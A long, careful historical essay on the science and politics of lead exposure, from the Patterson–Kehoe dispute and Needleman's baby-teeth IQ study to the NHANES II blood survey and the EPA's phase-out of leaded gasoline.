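Patterson had not shown this last point. His paper was about exposure, and he had no measurements of anyone's health or intelligence. He later speculated on the radio that lead might be a root cause of many social problems. Kehoe, who thought a geochemist should not be making medical claims, was right that Patterson had not demonstrated any illness. But Patterson's estimate weakened Kehoe's position even without proof of harm, because if the typical level was not natural, finding lead in everyone was no longer a reason to think it safe.

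Kehoe also attacked the estimate itself. He asked why Patterson had left lithium, magnesium and aluminium out of some of his comparisons, and how he could know the natural amounts of germanium and thallium in the body when chemists had not ordinarily found them there. These were fair questions about an indirect method, but later measurements showed that Patterson had been too cautious. Needleman and Gee put the rise in body lead since pre-industrial times at about 600-fold, and Patterson said in 1995 that the natural ratio of lead to calcium was lower than his estimate by another factor of ten.

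### A century of hair from Utah

Patterson and others recovered the natural baseline from ancient remains, such as mummies from before the Iron Age. Researchers can also recover more recent levels if somebody has kept the right material. Many families in Utah preserve locks of hair in scrapbooks. In *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) measured lead in hair grown between 1916 and 2024. The donors came from families around Salt Lake City, and many gave both a present-day sample and one from childhood.

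| Years | Average lead in hair (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1916–1959 | 43.0 |
| 1960–1969 | 60.5 |
| 1970–1979 | 49.7 |
| 1980–1989 | 14.9 |
| 1990–1999 | 9.6 |
| 2000–2009 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.5 |

The fall since the 1960s and 1970s is about a hundredfold, so the study's small size hardly weakens the general conclusion, though it does limit what anyone can say about particular decades. The table covers only 47 people, 16 of them in the last period and fewer than 11 in each of the others. The participants came from studies of unusually long-lived families, so they were not a cross-section of Utah.

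The hair samples also cannot show how much of the decline was due to gasoline. Two large lead smelters operated in the Salt Lake Valley until about 1972. Cerling and colleagues calculate that gasoline released about 960 grams of lead per American in 1970, but they attribute the decline to both the end of smelting and the change in fuel. Lead levels in the hair were still high in the 1970s, when the smelters had mostly closed, and fell sharply in the 1980s, as refiners removed lead from gasoline. That timing points towards gasoline, but the evidence is weak because there are so few samples and smelter dust was still in the soil.

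Lead settles on the surface of hair, so hair mainly indicates how much lead was in a person's surroundings. Cerling told the University of Utah, in its piece *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*, that hair does not really capture the concentration in blood that reaches the brain.

The oldest samples are not a natural baseline either, because smelting in the valley began in 1872 and Utahns had plenty of lead around them before leaded gasoline went on sale. *Human Exposure to Heavy Metals over the Last 100 Years* also found more lead in older hair. The median was 7.76 parts per million in hair from 28 people who lived a century ago, 17 times the 0.45 in hair from 33 living people.

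### Kehoe's review and Patterson's contracts

Katharine Boucot, the editor of *Archives of Environmental Health*, had asked Patterson for an editorial and received a long article. She sent it to several reviewers, including Kehoe. In April 1965 Kehoe called Patterson's inferences "remarkably naive" but advised her to print the article, because Patterson should be allowed to "speak in such a way as to display these faults". He said that the paper had to be "faced and demolished", but conceded that the issue was too important to ignore. Humans had changed their chemical environment, he wrote, and the question was whether the body could adapt. He thought it had adapted to lead.

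Needleman objects that humans have been exposed to lead on a large scale for only a few thousand years, far too short a time to evolve a defence. Kehoe may have meant that a person's existing ways of excreting lead were sufficient, a more plausible claim. The argument would then depend on his balance experiments and on how much lead the lungs absorb.

Other toxicologists were angry that a geologist was writing about human health, and some attacked Boucot for publishing the paper. Herbert Stokinger, a senior toxicologist at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, complained to her but admitted that the paper would start "a large and necessary program of investigation".

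The oil industry had funded part of Patterson's ocean research, because his mentor at Caltech, Harrison Brown, had persuaded a consortium of oil companies that lead isotopes might help them find oil. By Patterson's account, the companies stopped paying when he wrote that the lead in the sea came from gasoline, and then tried to persuade the US Atomic Energy Commission to cut him off too. He also told Needleman that Ethyl representatives had visited him and tried to "buy [him] out through research support". He replied with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day shut down their business. Afterwards he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a substantial one with the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees asked the head of his department to dismiss him.

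Patterson gave these accounts nearly thirty years later, and funders end contracts for many reasons. The loss of the oil money is the easiest part to believe, since a company has little reason to pay for research that threatens its product. Caltech kept him, and he continued his work with grants from the National Science Foundation and later the National Institutes of Health. Kehoe's laboratory did not have this independence, because nearly all its money for lead research came from one industry.

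### The Senate hearings of 1966

In December 1965 the Public Health Service held a national meeting on lead, which Patterson credited to his paper. He said most of the service then came to agree with him. In June 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, chair of the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution, addressed lead in hearings on air pollution.

Surgeon General William Stewart testified before Kehoe did. He said that lower exposures might have subtle but serious effects, that children and pregnant women might be especially vulnerable, and that some studies had linked lead to mental retardation in children. Needleman thinks this was perhaps the first time the government had put such a concern on record.

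Kehoe told the senators that researchers had studied lead more intensively, for longer, and with more definite results than any other question about air pollution and health. He said refiners could safely add more lead to gasoline. Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning. Kehoe replied that few people "would be as certain as I am at this point" and added that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive.

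Muskie also asked Kehoe how the air of Cincinnati could contain no more lead than it had thirty years earlier, as Kehoe claimed, when traffic had grown enormously. Kehoe replied that the city had burned poor coal during the war and cleaner coal afterwards, which could have offset the lead from cars. According to Needleman, Kehoe's team had taken more of its early samples than of its later ones in industrial districts, so the average could have fallen even if the air in each place had not improved. Kehoe's figures therefore could not show that lead levels were steady, though this does not prove that they were rising. Patterson testified a week later that a separate federal network of air monitors had recorded an increase in the city.

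Patterson also compared people in American cities with people outside them. City dwellers had about 50 percent more lead in their blood, and he argued that differences in diet could not explain the gap, so the extra lead had to come from the air. Both groups were far above the natural level, so the comparison could show where some of the lead came from but not how much harm it did. Patterson told Muskie that the body responds to a poison along a continuum, with no abrupt change from no response to a response, and that classical lead poisoning was only the extreme end. This contradicted the idea of a threshold and implied a dose-response relationship that researchers could measure. He was drawing on general toxicology, and no one had yet measured the effect in children with ordinary amounts of lead.

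He was harshest about the Public Health Service, which had worked with the lead industry on a survey of lead in the air and blood in three cities. The survey, published in 1965, found no consistent upward trend in airborne lead and described blood levels as within the accepted range. Patterson said that it had failed to distinguish natural levels from typical ones. When Muskie asked whether it was not logical to separate natural, typical and contaminated levels, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also told the senators that joining with an industry to judge whether its product was dangerous was "a direct abrogation and violation of the duties" of a health agency.

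### After the hearings

The hearings weakened Kehoe's authority but did not end the industry's influence. In 1970 the newly created EPA paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the evidence on airborne lead. The council left Patterson off the committee and appointed Kehoe as a consultant, along with scientists from DuPont and Ethyl. It asked a DuPont employee to write the sections on lead's effects in adults and on additives like TEL. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised the lead in people's blood, and no evidence of harm at low levels. The industry publicised it widely.

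Patterson sat on a second committee, which reported in 1980, and persuaded it to print his dissent as a separate chapter. He illustrated the chapter with three human figures representing people before the Iron Age, present-day Americans and a patient with lead poisoning. Kehoe had mistaken the lead levels of present-day Americans for the natural levels of people before the Iron Age.

By then the industry was no longer paying for nearly all the research, as it once had. In 1970 the Surgeon General had called for doctors to identify children with "undue" lead exposure, and federal agencies began funding studies of what lead did to them. Needleman used some of that money to collect baby teeth.

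## The baby-teeth study of 1979 and the fight over it

### A record of past exposure

Herbert Needleman was a paediatrician with some training in psychiatry who saw patients at a community health centre in North Philadelphia. One of them was a likeable teenager who had trouble with words and ideas, and Needleman wondered how many patients like him had undetected lead poisoning. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, retells the story from a 2005 interview with Needleman.

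Needleman could not use a blood test to measure a child's past exposure, because blood clears most of its lead within weeks (Manmee, 2012). Toddlers take in a lot of lead from dust and paint because they put things in their mouths, but researchers usually wait until children reach school age to give them a dependable intelligence test. By then the blood and soft tissues may have lost much of the lead, while the damage to the brain remains.

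A 1975 study of children living near a lead smelter, *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption*, had this weakness. It compared children whose blood lead averaged 48 µg/dL with others who averaged 27. The first group scored lower on the part of the IQ test that uses puzzles and patterns (95 against 103), but full-scale IQ did not differ. The children were eight or nine on average, and many had lived there all their lives, so some in the lower-lead group could have had much higher levels as toddlers.

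Bone stores lead for years, but Needleman could not ask healthy children to undergo bone biopsies. Dentine, the hard tissue under a tooth's enamel, also stores lead, and children start shedding their baby teeth at about six. Needleman bought the teeth, according to EHN's *Reflections upon the death of a hero*. But Gulson points out in *Lead in Deciduous Teeth* that the parts of a tooth record different periods of childhood, so analyzing a whole tooth can understate exposure.

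In January 1972 Needleman published a trial of the method in *Nature*. He had measured lead in 69 teeth from dental clinics in inner-city Philadelphia and 40 from suburban clinics. The inner-city teeth averaged 51.1 parts per million (ppm) and the suburban teeth 11.1 ppm. This showed that lead in teeth could be used to distinguish children from more and less contaminated places, but he had not yet tested anyone's intelligence.

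### What the 1979 study did

Between 1975 and 1978, Needleman's team recruited first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns next to Boston. Teachers collected the children's baby teeth, and more than 2,100 children gave at least one. The laboratory staff who analysed the teeth knew nothing about the children's histories. The team published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 1979 as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead*.

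The paper contains two comparisons, which later summaries often confuse. For the first, the team gave a long set of tests to 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low dentine lead. Testing only the two ends of the range saves money and makes an effect easier to see, because the groups differ as much as possible in exposure. It also makes the result depend heavily on the rules for assigning children to each group. The team left out children who had diagnosed lead poisoning, a low birth weight or a first language other than English (O'Connor, 2023, *Scientists Correlate Lead Exposure with Intelligence*). Any of these could have affected the scores for reasons other than unnoticed lead exposure.

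The tests included a standard children's IQ test (the revised Wechsler scale) and tests of hearing, language, attention and reaction time. Parents gave a medical and social history, answered questions about their attitudes to their children and took a vocabulary test as a rough measure of their IQ. The team examined 39 variables besides lead.

The high-lead children scored significantly lower on the IQ test, particularly its verbal parts. They also did worse on three other tests of how well they processed sounds and speech and on one test of attention. None of the 39 variables accounted for the differences. EDF, an environmental advocacy group, puts the IQ gap at four points.

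A gap of four IQ points is small for a study of this size. Groups of 58 and 100 have about as much statistical power as two groups of 73, which by Lehr's formula can reliably detect a difference of about seven points. If the true gap was four points, another team repeating the study exactly would probably have missed it. Adjusting for parents' IQ narrows the spread of scores and improves the odds somewhat. Later small studies that disagreed with Needleman's were therefore weak evidence against him. For the same reason, his own positive result needed confirmation from larger samples.

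The second comparison used teachers' ratings of classroom behaviour. Without knowing the lead levels, teachers answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each of the 2,146 children whose teeth the laboratory had analysed, such as whether the child was easily distracted or could follow a sequence of directions. The team sorted the children into six bands of dentine lead, from under 5.1 ppm to over 27 ppm. The share of bad reports rose with each band, and children in the top band did significantly worse than those in the bottom band on nine of the 11 questions. Patterson had predicted this kind of dose-response relationship to the Senate in 1966. But the team did not adjust the ratings for family background, so poverty could have produced part of the rise.

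None of these children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The paper concluded that regulators should re-examine the permissible exposure levels for children. The low-lead children had absorbed some lead too, so the study could only compare children with more lead to children with less.

### Fair objections

The most obvious objection was that the families differed. The Pump Handle describes the two groups as similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ, but O'Connor reports social differences between them, so poverty could have confounded the results. Statisticians can adjust for what they have measured, but a short vocabulary test and a few questions give only a crude picture of a parent's intelligence and a child's home. Some of the effect of family background will therefore remain after the adjustment and look like an effect of lead.

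Critics also asked whether another team making different but reasonable choices would have got the same answer. The main result came from 158 of more than 2,100 children, and it depended on which children the original team left out and which of the 39 variables it included in the final calculation. A researcher who tries several versions can end up with a favourable one without intending to deceive.

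The EPA had reason to settle these questions because it was revising the document on which it based its lead standards. In 1983 it asked a panel of outside experts to examine Needleman's paper alongside work by Claire Ernhart, a psychologist in Cleveland who had found little or no effect once she took parents' IQ into account. The panel judged that neither study, as published, supported or refuted the idea that low levels of lead impaired children. Needleman then reanalysed his data with further adjustments, and the association with lead remained. The EPA's revised document, *Air Quality Criteria for Lead*, went through two rounds of public comment and three critiques by the agency's scientific advisers, according to its covering letter.

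### The misconduct charges

In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. They had examined his data as expert witnesses for companies that the federal government was suing over lead waste in Utah. Needleman was an expert for the government in the same case. The University of Pittsburgh, his employer, investigated the accusation under federal supervision.

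The federal Office of Research Integrity, which handles such cases, does not normally name people it clears, but its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) names Needleman because he had sued over the office's procedures. The annual report states that the office accepted the university's report, which did not find misconduct, and that a court dismissed his suit in November 1994.

Elsewhere the annual report summarises an unnamed case that is almost certainly his. Two researchers had alleged that a scientist falsified work on "a significant public health issue" by making biased choices of control variables and subjects and by misreporting methods and results. The university concluded that he had not biased the results, but recommended that he correct the published description of his procedures and open the complete data to any interested scholar. The federal office found inaccuracies in the reported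 procedures and three misplaced points on a graph supporting the hypothesis, but judged this insufficient for a finding of misconduct.

The critics were right that the paper misdescribed what the team had done. Their claim that someone had rigged the result appears to have been wrong, based on two investigations. The inquiry exposed errors and gave other scientists access to the data.

In *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008), Needleman argues that scientists whose findings threaten a valuable product should expect accusations that have little to do with science. Scarr's reply to him in the 1990s, *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, objects that he met criticism with sarcasm and portrayed investigators as conspirators with the lead industry. Scarr's objection is fair to the extent that paid witnesses can still find real mistakes, and these witnesses found some. The industry's interest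 helps explain why the 1979 study attracted such scrutiny. Plenty of papers from the 1970s would probably turn out to have a misplotted point or an inaccurate paragraph on methods if a company paid experts to go through the records.

The case cleared Needleman, but he told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while it was pending.

### Children followed from birth

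The dispute over 158 children in Massachusetts mattered less and less because other teams had begun to follow children from birth. They tested the children's blood repeatedly in the early years and their intelligence later, so they did not need teeth to estimate past lead exposure. *Port Pirie Cohort Study* (McMichael, Baghurst and colleagues, 1988) followed 537 children born near a lead smelter in Australia between 1979 and 1982. The team tested the mothers' blood during pregnancy and at delivery, and the children's at 6, 15 and 24 months and then every year.

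If poverty were the real cause of the low scores, the link with lead should disappear among children whose lead exposure had little to do with poverty. One group that provides something like that test is a Boston cohort. These children were not deprived. Their cognitive scores averaged about one standard deviation above the national mean, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and their blood lead at age two averaged only 6.5 µg/dL. Bellinger and his colleagues found that an extra 10 µg/dL at age two went with an IQ 5.8 points lower at age ten. The estimate was imprecise (the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 9.9) because only 148 children completed the study. Blood lead at other ages showed no significant link, which weakens the result a little, because testing many ages makes a chance finding more likely.

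The other group grew up in Dunedin, New Zealand, where gasoline was unusually high in lead. Researchers measured the lead in 565 people's blood at age 11 and their IQ at age 38. Those who had more than 10 µg/dL as children scored 4.25 points lower on average than their less exposed peers and had also lost points compared with their own childhood scores, according to Therapy Toronto's *Consequences of lead exposure in childhood*. Social class is a poor explanation for these results because lead in Dunedin affected all classes, unlike in the United States (Bichell 2017).

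Careful reviewers were slower to commit themselves. Pocock, Smith and Baghurst (1994) reviewed 26 studies in *Environmental lead and children's intelligence*. They concluded that low-level lead might cause a small IQ deficit, of one or two points for a rise in blood lead from 10 to 20 µg/dL, but that other explanations still needed considering, which was a reasonable position at the time.

### The pooled analysis

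Bruce Lanphear, a physician at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, then led the work of combining the original data from the cohorts. He worked with colleagues who included Needleman and several scientists who had run the separate studies. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* covers 1,333 children from seven cohorts, followed from birth or infancy until they were between five and ten years old. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points.

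The loss was not evenly spread over that range. The analysis used a log-linear model, in which each doubling of blood lead costs the same number of points. The 6.9-point figure is enough to recover the slope:

slope = 6.9 ÷ ln(30 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 2.73

loss in IQ points ≈ 2.73 × ln(higher level ÷ lower level)

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
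| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

More than half of the IQ loss occurs below 10 µg/dL, which was the official cutoff when the analysis appeared. A child whose blood lead rises from 5 to 10 loses 1.9 points, while one whose level rises from 15 to 20 loses 0.8, though the child at 20 has still lost more in total. Lanphear made the same comparison in a press release from Cincinnati Children's.

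The formula does not work far outside the range that the researchers measured. Extending it down to the estimated pre-industrial level of 0.016 µg/dL would add almost 14 points to the loss, but nobody has shown that this additional loss occurs.

### Is the curve really steeper at low doses?

Evidence for the steeper slope had appeared two years earlier. In *Intellectual Impairment in Children with Blood Lead Concentrations below 10 µg per Deciliter*, Canfield, Henderson and colleagues (2003) studied children in Rochester, New York. Over the whole range, a 10 µg/dL increase in blood lead was associated with a loss of 4.6 IQ points, but the increase from 1 to 10 µg/dL alone was associated with a loss of 7.4. The team adjusted for nine factors, including the mother's IQ, household income and a rating of the home based on direct observation. Needleman and Bellinger then looked again at 48 Boston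 children whose blood lead had never exceeded 10 µg/dL. In a letter quoted by The LEAD Group, an Australian campaign, they reported the same inverse relationship between blood lead and IQ, apparently even below 5 µg/dL.

Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, criticized the pooled analysis, which included data from her own cohort. She objected that it had relied on blood lead measured at about the time of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest association with IQ. She argued that the association might be strongest because the analysis had not controlled well for other things in the children's lives at that age. She also pointed out that three of the four measures of exposure showed no significant link with IQ among the children with the lowest lead levels.

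Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had decided before the analysis to use whichever measure of lead best predicted IQ, to avoid making many comparisons. They wrote that the investigators, who had originally included Ernhart, had agreed on this. They added that several other studies had found recent or lifetime average lead a better predictor than early measurements.

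Both points have some merit. Fixing the rule in advance prevents researchers from picking the result they want, but the strongest of four associations will still tend to be slightly exaggerated. Only 103 of the 1,333 children had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, and a sample that small will often miss a real effect, so the non-significant results are weak evidence either way. But the difference in slope between these children and the rest was significant (p = 0.015), and the Rochester and Boston data are consistent with it. The steeper slope is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Whether lead lowers IQ at these levels does not depend on the shape of the curve.

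Lead also has a small influence on any one child. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children*, a 2004 review, estimates that it accounts for 1 to 4% of the variation in children's cognitive ability, while social and parenting factors account for 40% or more. A teacher trying to find out why a particular pupil was struggling would nearly always do better to look at something other than lead. Lead could still lower scores by several points on average, since the children in such studies differ from one another by far more than that.

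### The falling cutoff

Each time researchers found harm at a lower dose, health officials had reason to lower the level at which they acted. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, describes a repeating cycle. Screening programmes found more children at risk, which prompted more research into the effects of lead. That research found harm at lower doses, so by definition more children counted as at risk.

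| Period | Blood lead (µg/dL) | Official or common use |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 | Cutoff for children |
| 1970 | 40 | Cutoff for children |
| Late 1970s | 30 | "Elevated" in a national survey |
| 1985 | 25 | Line for further testing and possible treatment |
| 1991 | 10 | Level of concern |
| 2012 | 5 | Reference value |
| 2021 | 3.5 | Reference value |

These numbers had different meanings. Wilson (1985), an EPA official, described the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) level of 25 µg/dL as the one above which a child needed further testing and possibly treatment, whereas the two reference values are statistical, not medical.

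With a lower cutoff, a majority of Americans could be counted as having elevated blood lead, instead of a minority. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) reported that 1.9% of Americans aged six months to 74 years had elevated levels, defined as 30 µg/dL or more, in the national survey of 1976 to 1980. Only 22% had less than 10 µg/dL.

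## How a national blood survey and a new law ended leaded gasoline

The survey that found so much lead in American blood also showed that a large part of it came from gasoline. The US government ran the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) to study Americans' health and diet, but it happened to collect blood while refiners were cutting the lead in their gasoline. They were doing so because of a law Congress had passed in 1970 and because carmakers had begun to install catalytic converters, which lead ruined.

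### A law, a device and public money

In 1925 Surgeon General Cumming had no federal power to restrict leaded gasoline. Congress created that power in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which let the head of the new EPA control or ban any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), which tested this power, the judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had no doubt that Congress was thinking of lead.

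The wording of the law determined how much proof the EPA needed. The House of Representatives wanted the agency to make specific findings from medical and scientific evidence. The Senate preferred fewer restrictions, and the final law required the EPA only to consider the evidence. The EPA had to make a finding only before an outright ban, when it had to find that the replacement would be less dangerous than the additive. Congress later reworded the main test to let the EPA act on pollution that "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger" public health. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) quote the new wording in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA's analysis of its last big cut.

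The Act also let the EPA restrict additives that damaged emission controls, and the agency used this power first. Carmakers planned to meet new pollution limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that removes carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides. Lead stops the converter from working, as the same court explained in a 1974 opinion published by Justia. In January 1973 the EPA ordered the fuel industry to make unleaded gasoline available starting in July 1974, in time for the 1975 models.

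Carmakers, even General Motors, now had a reason to want unleaded fuel, whatever they thought about lead's effects on health. When the EPA limited lead on health grounds, four chemical makers and a refiners' association challenged the limits in court, but no carmaker joined them. Converters alone would have removed lead slowly, though, because older cars could keep burning leaded fuel. About 90% of American gasoline still contained lead in 1976.

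The third change was federal funding for screening and for research like Needleman's. CDC-funded programmes in many cities tested about 125,000 children for lead every quarter. In 1979 Irwin Billick, of the federal housing department, compared the results for several hundred thousand New York children with local gasoline sales, and found that average blood lead rose and fell with the lead in the fuel. The city had chosen these children because they were likely to be exposed to lead paint, which should have made any effect of gasoline harder to see.

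### Limits before proof

The EPA first proposed health limits on lead in gasoline in February 1972. It had hoped to identify how much lead in the air was dangerous, but decided after public comments that this was virtually impossible, because people also absorbed lead from food, paint and dust. It asked instead how much gasoline added to the total, and whether that addition mattered. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to speed up the decision, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to make it.

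The resulting limits applied to the average lead content of all gasoline, leaded and unleaded together. That average was to fall to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979, according to the first court ruling on the limits, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). Cerling and colleagues put the pre-1970 figure at about 2.2 grams. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, two people who worked on the rule call it the first successful federal attempt to regulate lead in gasoline in the 50 years since scientists first raised the question.

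The EPA said that exhaust lead presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, but it did not claim to have shown that gasoline had injured anyone. It made this assessment more than five years before Needleman published his results.

### Lost by one vote, then won by one

Ethyl, DuPont and the other companies challenged the limits in the federal appeals court in Washington. In December 1974 a panel of judges struck down the limits, with one judge dissenting. The EPA asked the full court to rehear the case, and in 1976 the court upheld the limits by five votes to four.

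The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it. Congress had required an "adverse effect" in another section of the Clean Air Act, so it knew how to require actual harm. Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The majority rejected this too, and held that danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify a rule, just as a large chance of a lesser harm can.

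Wright also explained why nobody could expect certainty about lead. Cars had been emitting it at the then-current rate for only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Researchers had no valid control group, could not easily separate one source of lead from another, and could not ethically dose people to get results sooner. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," he wrote.

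Ethyl's other main argument was that the EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. The majority replied that a person with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from air alone would be in no danger, and neither would a person with 30 from food alone. But a person exposed to both would have 60, a definite threat to health. Under Ethyl's rule the EPA could never act, because no source except perhaps paint would be dangerous by itself.

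The court's standard fell between the proof of harm that the companies had demanded in 1925 and the proof of safety that some critics had wanted. The EPA had to give reasons for finding a significant risk and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The court checked only whether the EPA's decision was rational and did not itself find that gasoline had harmed children.

The judges also repeated an old mistake about the natural level of lead in blood. Citing the National Research Council's 1972 report, they wrote that everyone had 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, even people in places with almost no lead in the air. Kehoe had made the same argument from his study of Mexican villagers. The EPA still won, because its case depended on how much lead gasoline added and did not require the natural level to be zero.

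### What NHANES II measured

The US Bureau of the Census chose 27,801 people in 64 areas to represent Americans aged six months to 74 years, excluding soldiers and people in institutions. Survey staff asked 16,563 of them for blood, including all the children under seven. About 39% gave none, leaving roughly 10,000 samples. Among children, 51% gave none. Schwartz and colleagues report that refusal was unrelated to race, sex, income or city living, and that the survey had recruited extra children to make up for it. A constant refusal rate would also distort the average blood lead level more than the trend.

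Contamination in the laboratory was a more serious worry. Patterson had shown how easily laboratories contaminate samples with lead. If this one had become cleaner between 1976 and 1980, it would have reported falling lead even if the lead in people's blood had not changed. The analysts measured each sample twice, and the organisers added at least one control sample, which the analysts could not recognise, to every 20 blood samples. Any drift in the laboratory would have shown up in the controls too, but they had no trend over the four years.

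In June 1983, Joseph Annest and colleagues at the federal health agencies reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that average blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from about 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. It fell in men and women, black and white Americans, and every age group. Over the same period, the lead used in gasoline fell by about half, according to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project.

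This was something like a natural experiment. There was no unexposed control group, but the country had reduced its exposure to lead, partly through the 1973 limits and partly through unleaded fuel for new cars. The survey measured the result, which it could not have done if it had started in 1981.

### The review of 1982

The companies that profited from leaded gasoline tried to reverse the cuts in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to EDF. When the EPA reviewed its limits in 1982, it had a contractor's analysis of NHANES II, and the CDC and the National Center for Health Statistics had reached similar results. The CDC endorsed the link between gasoline and blood lead in its comments on the rule. Supporters of weaker limits could no longer say that the effect on people was unknown, because there was now an estimate of how much more lead would end up in people's blood if gasoline contained more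 of it.

The EPA tightened the rule in October 1982, partly because the old limit applied to the average across all of a refiner's gasoline, including unleaded. With a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon, for example, a refiner could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon if half its gasoline was unleaded, and 2 grams if three quarters was. Total lead would therefore not fall as drivers switched to unleaded fuel. The new limit was 1.10 grams per *leaded* gallon, and the EPA expected it to cut lead use by 34% more than the old rule would have. Refineries could still trade, so one could exceed the limit if it paid another to stay below it.

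The 1982 rule began to phase out the looser limits for small refineries. In January 1983 a court struck down the temporary limit on some of their gasoline, 1.90 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline (Environmental Law Reporter, *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, 1983).

In 1982 the EPA predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but by 1985 it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion. The main reason was that about 16% of drivers whose cars needed unleaded gasoline were buying leaded, which was typically about seven cents a gallon cheaper. The leaded gasoline ruined their catalytic converters and added lead to the air.

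### Testing whether gasoline was the cause

In March 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 from July and 0.10 from January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues supplied the analysis behind the rule. They thought a precautionary rule did not need proof of causation, but they tested for it anyway, because gasoline lead and blood lead could have fallen together for four years by coincidence.

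They began with the size of the effect. After adjusting for age, income, smoking, diet, region and other factors, they estimated that every 100 metric tons of lead burned per day in gasoline added 2.14 µg/dL to the average white American's blood. Average use during the survey was 426 tons a day, so:

blood lead from gasoline ≈ 2.14 × (426 ÷ 100) ≈ 9.1 µg/dL

That was more than half of the lead in people's blood. The formula also roughly fits the fall in blood lead. If lead use halved steadily and averaged 426 tons a day, it fell from about 570 to 285 tons a day. The formula then predicts a drop of about 6 µg/dL, close to the measured drop of 5.4. The 2.14 came from the same blood samples, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does mean that gasoline was enough to explain the whole decline.

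Schwartz and colleagues' best statistical test used timing. Half of the lead in blood disappears in about 30 days. If gasoline was the cause, sales in the month before a blood test should predict the result better than sales two months before, and also better than sales in the same month, because some of that fuel was burned after the test. If gasoline sales only happened to be falling at the same time as something else that lowered blood lead, all three months should predict equally well. They found that the previous month predicted best and that sales two months before the test had half as large an effect, as the 30-day figure implies.

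Blood lead also rose every summer, when Americans drove more, and fell in winter. Once the analysis accounted for gasoline use, the season no longer helped explain blood lead levels. A slow improvement in something else, such as housing, could explain the long decline but not the rise every summer.

They also added the date of each blood sample to the calculation, to stand in for any unknown cause that was declining over time. The date was not statistically significant, and the estimated effect of gasoline shrank by 23%. So another trend might explain some of the effect, but most of it remained.

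The NHANES II mobile teams visited different places in different years, so if they had gone to the dirtiest cities first, blood lead would have seemed to fall even if it hadn't. Schwartz and colleagues allowed each location to have its own average, which made their result depend heavily on changes within a single place over about two months. The estimated effect of gasoline changed by only about 5%.

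Lead paint, the other obvious source, did not explain the decline. Blood lead fell 37% in adults, who rarely eat paint, and 42% in children, and government programmes had removed lead paint from only 50,000 of some 30 million homes. Chicago allowed a more direct check, because inspectors there had looked for lead paint in more than 80,000 homes. Gasoline strongly predicted high blood lead among children with no paint hazard at home, who were over 80% of those tested. Among the other children, the relationship was in the same direction but statistically weaker. Diet did not explain the decline either, since food surveys found no downward trend in the lead people ate.

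Researchers in Italy had come closest to an experiment in the late 1970s, when they changed the isotopes of the lead in Turin's gasoline and tracked the change in people's blood. They estimated that at least 25% of the lead in residents' blood, or 6 µg/dL, came from gasoline. That share is smaller than the American estimate, but Turin had more lead from other sources, and the isotopes in blood were still changing when the experiment ended. Both estimates show a large contribution from gasoline.

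All this evidence concerned whether leaded gasoline raised the level of lead in people's blood. Whether that lead lowered intelligence depended on other studies, which were still in dispute in 1985.

### Costs, benefits and spark plugs

To estimate the cost of the cut, the EPA used a computer model of American refineries that finds the cheapest way to make a given set of fuels. The agency ran the model with the old limit and the new one and compared the costs. Lead was the cheapest way to prevent knock, so replacing it required extra processing or more expensive additives. The estimated extra cost was less than $100 million for the second half of 1985 and $608 million for 1986, and it fell after that as older cars left the road.

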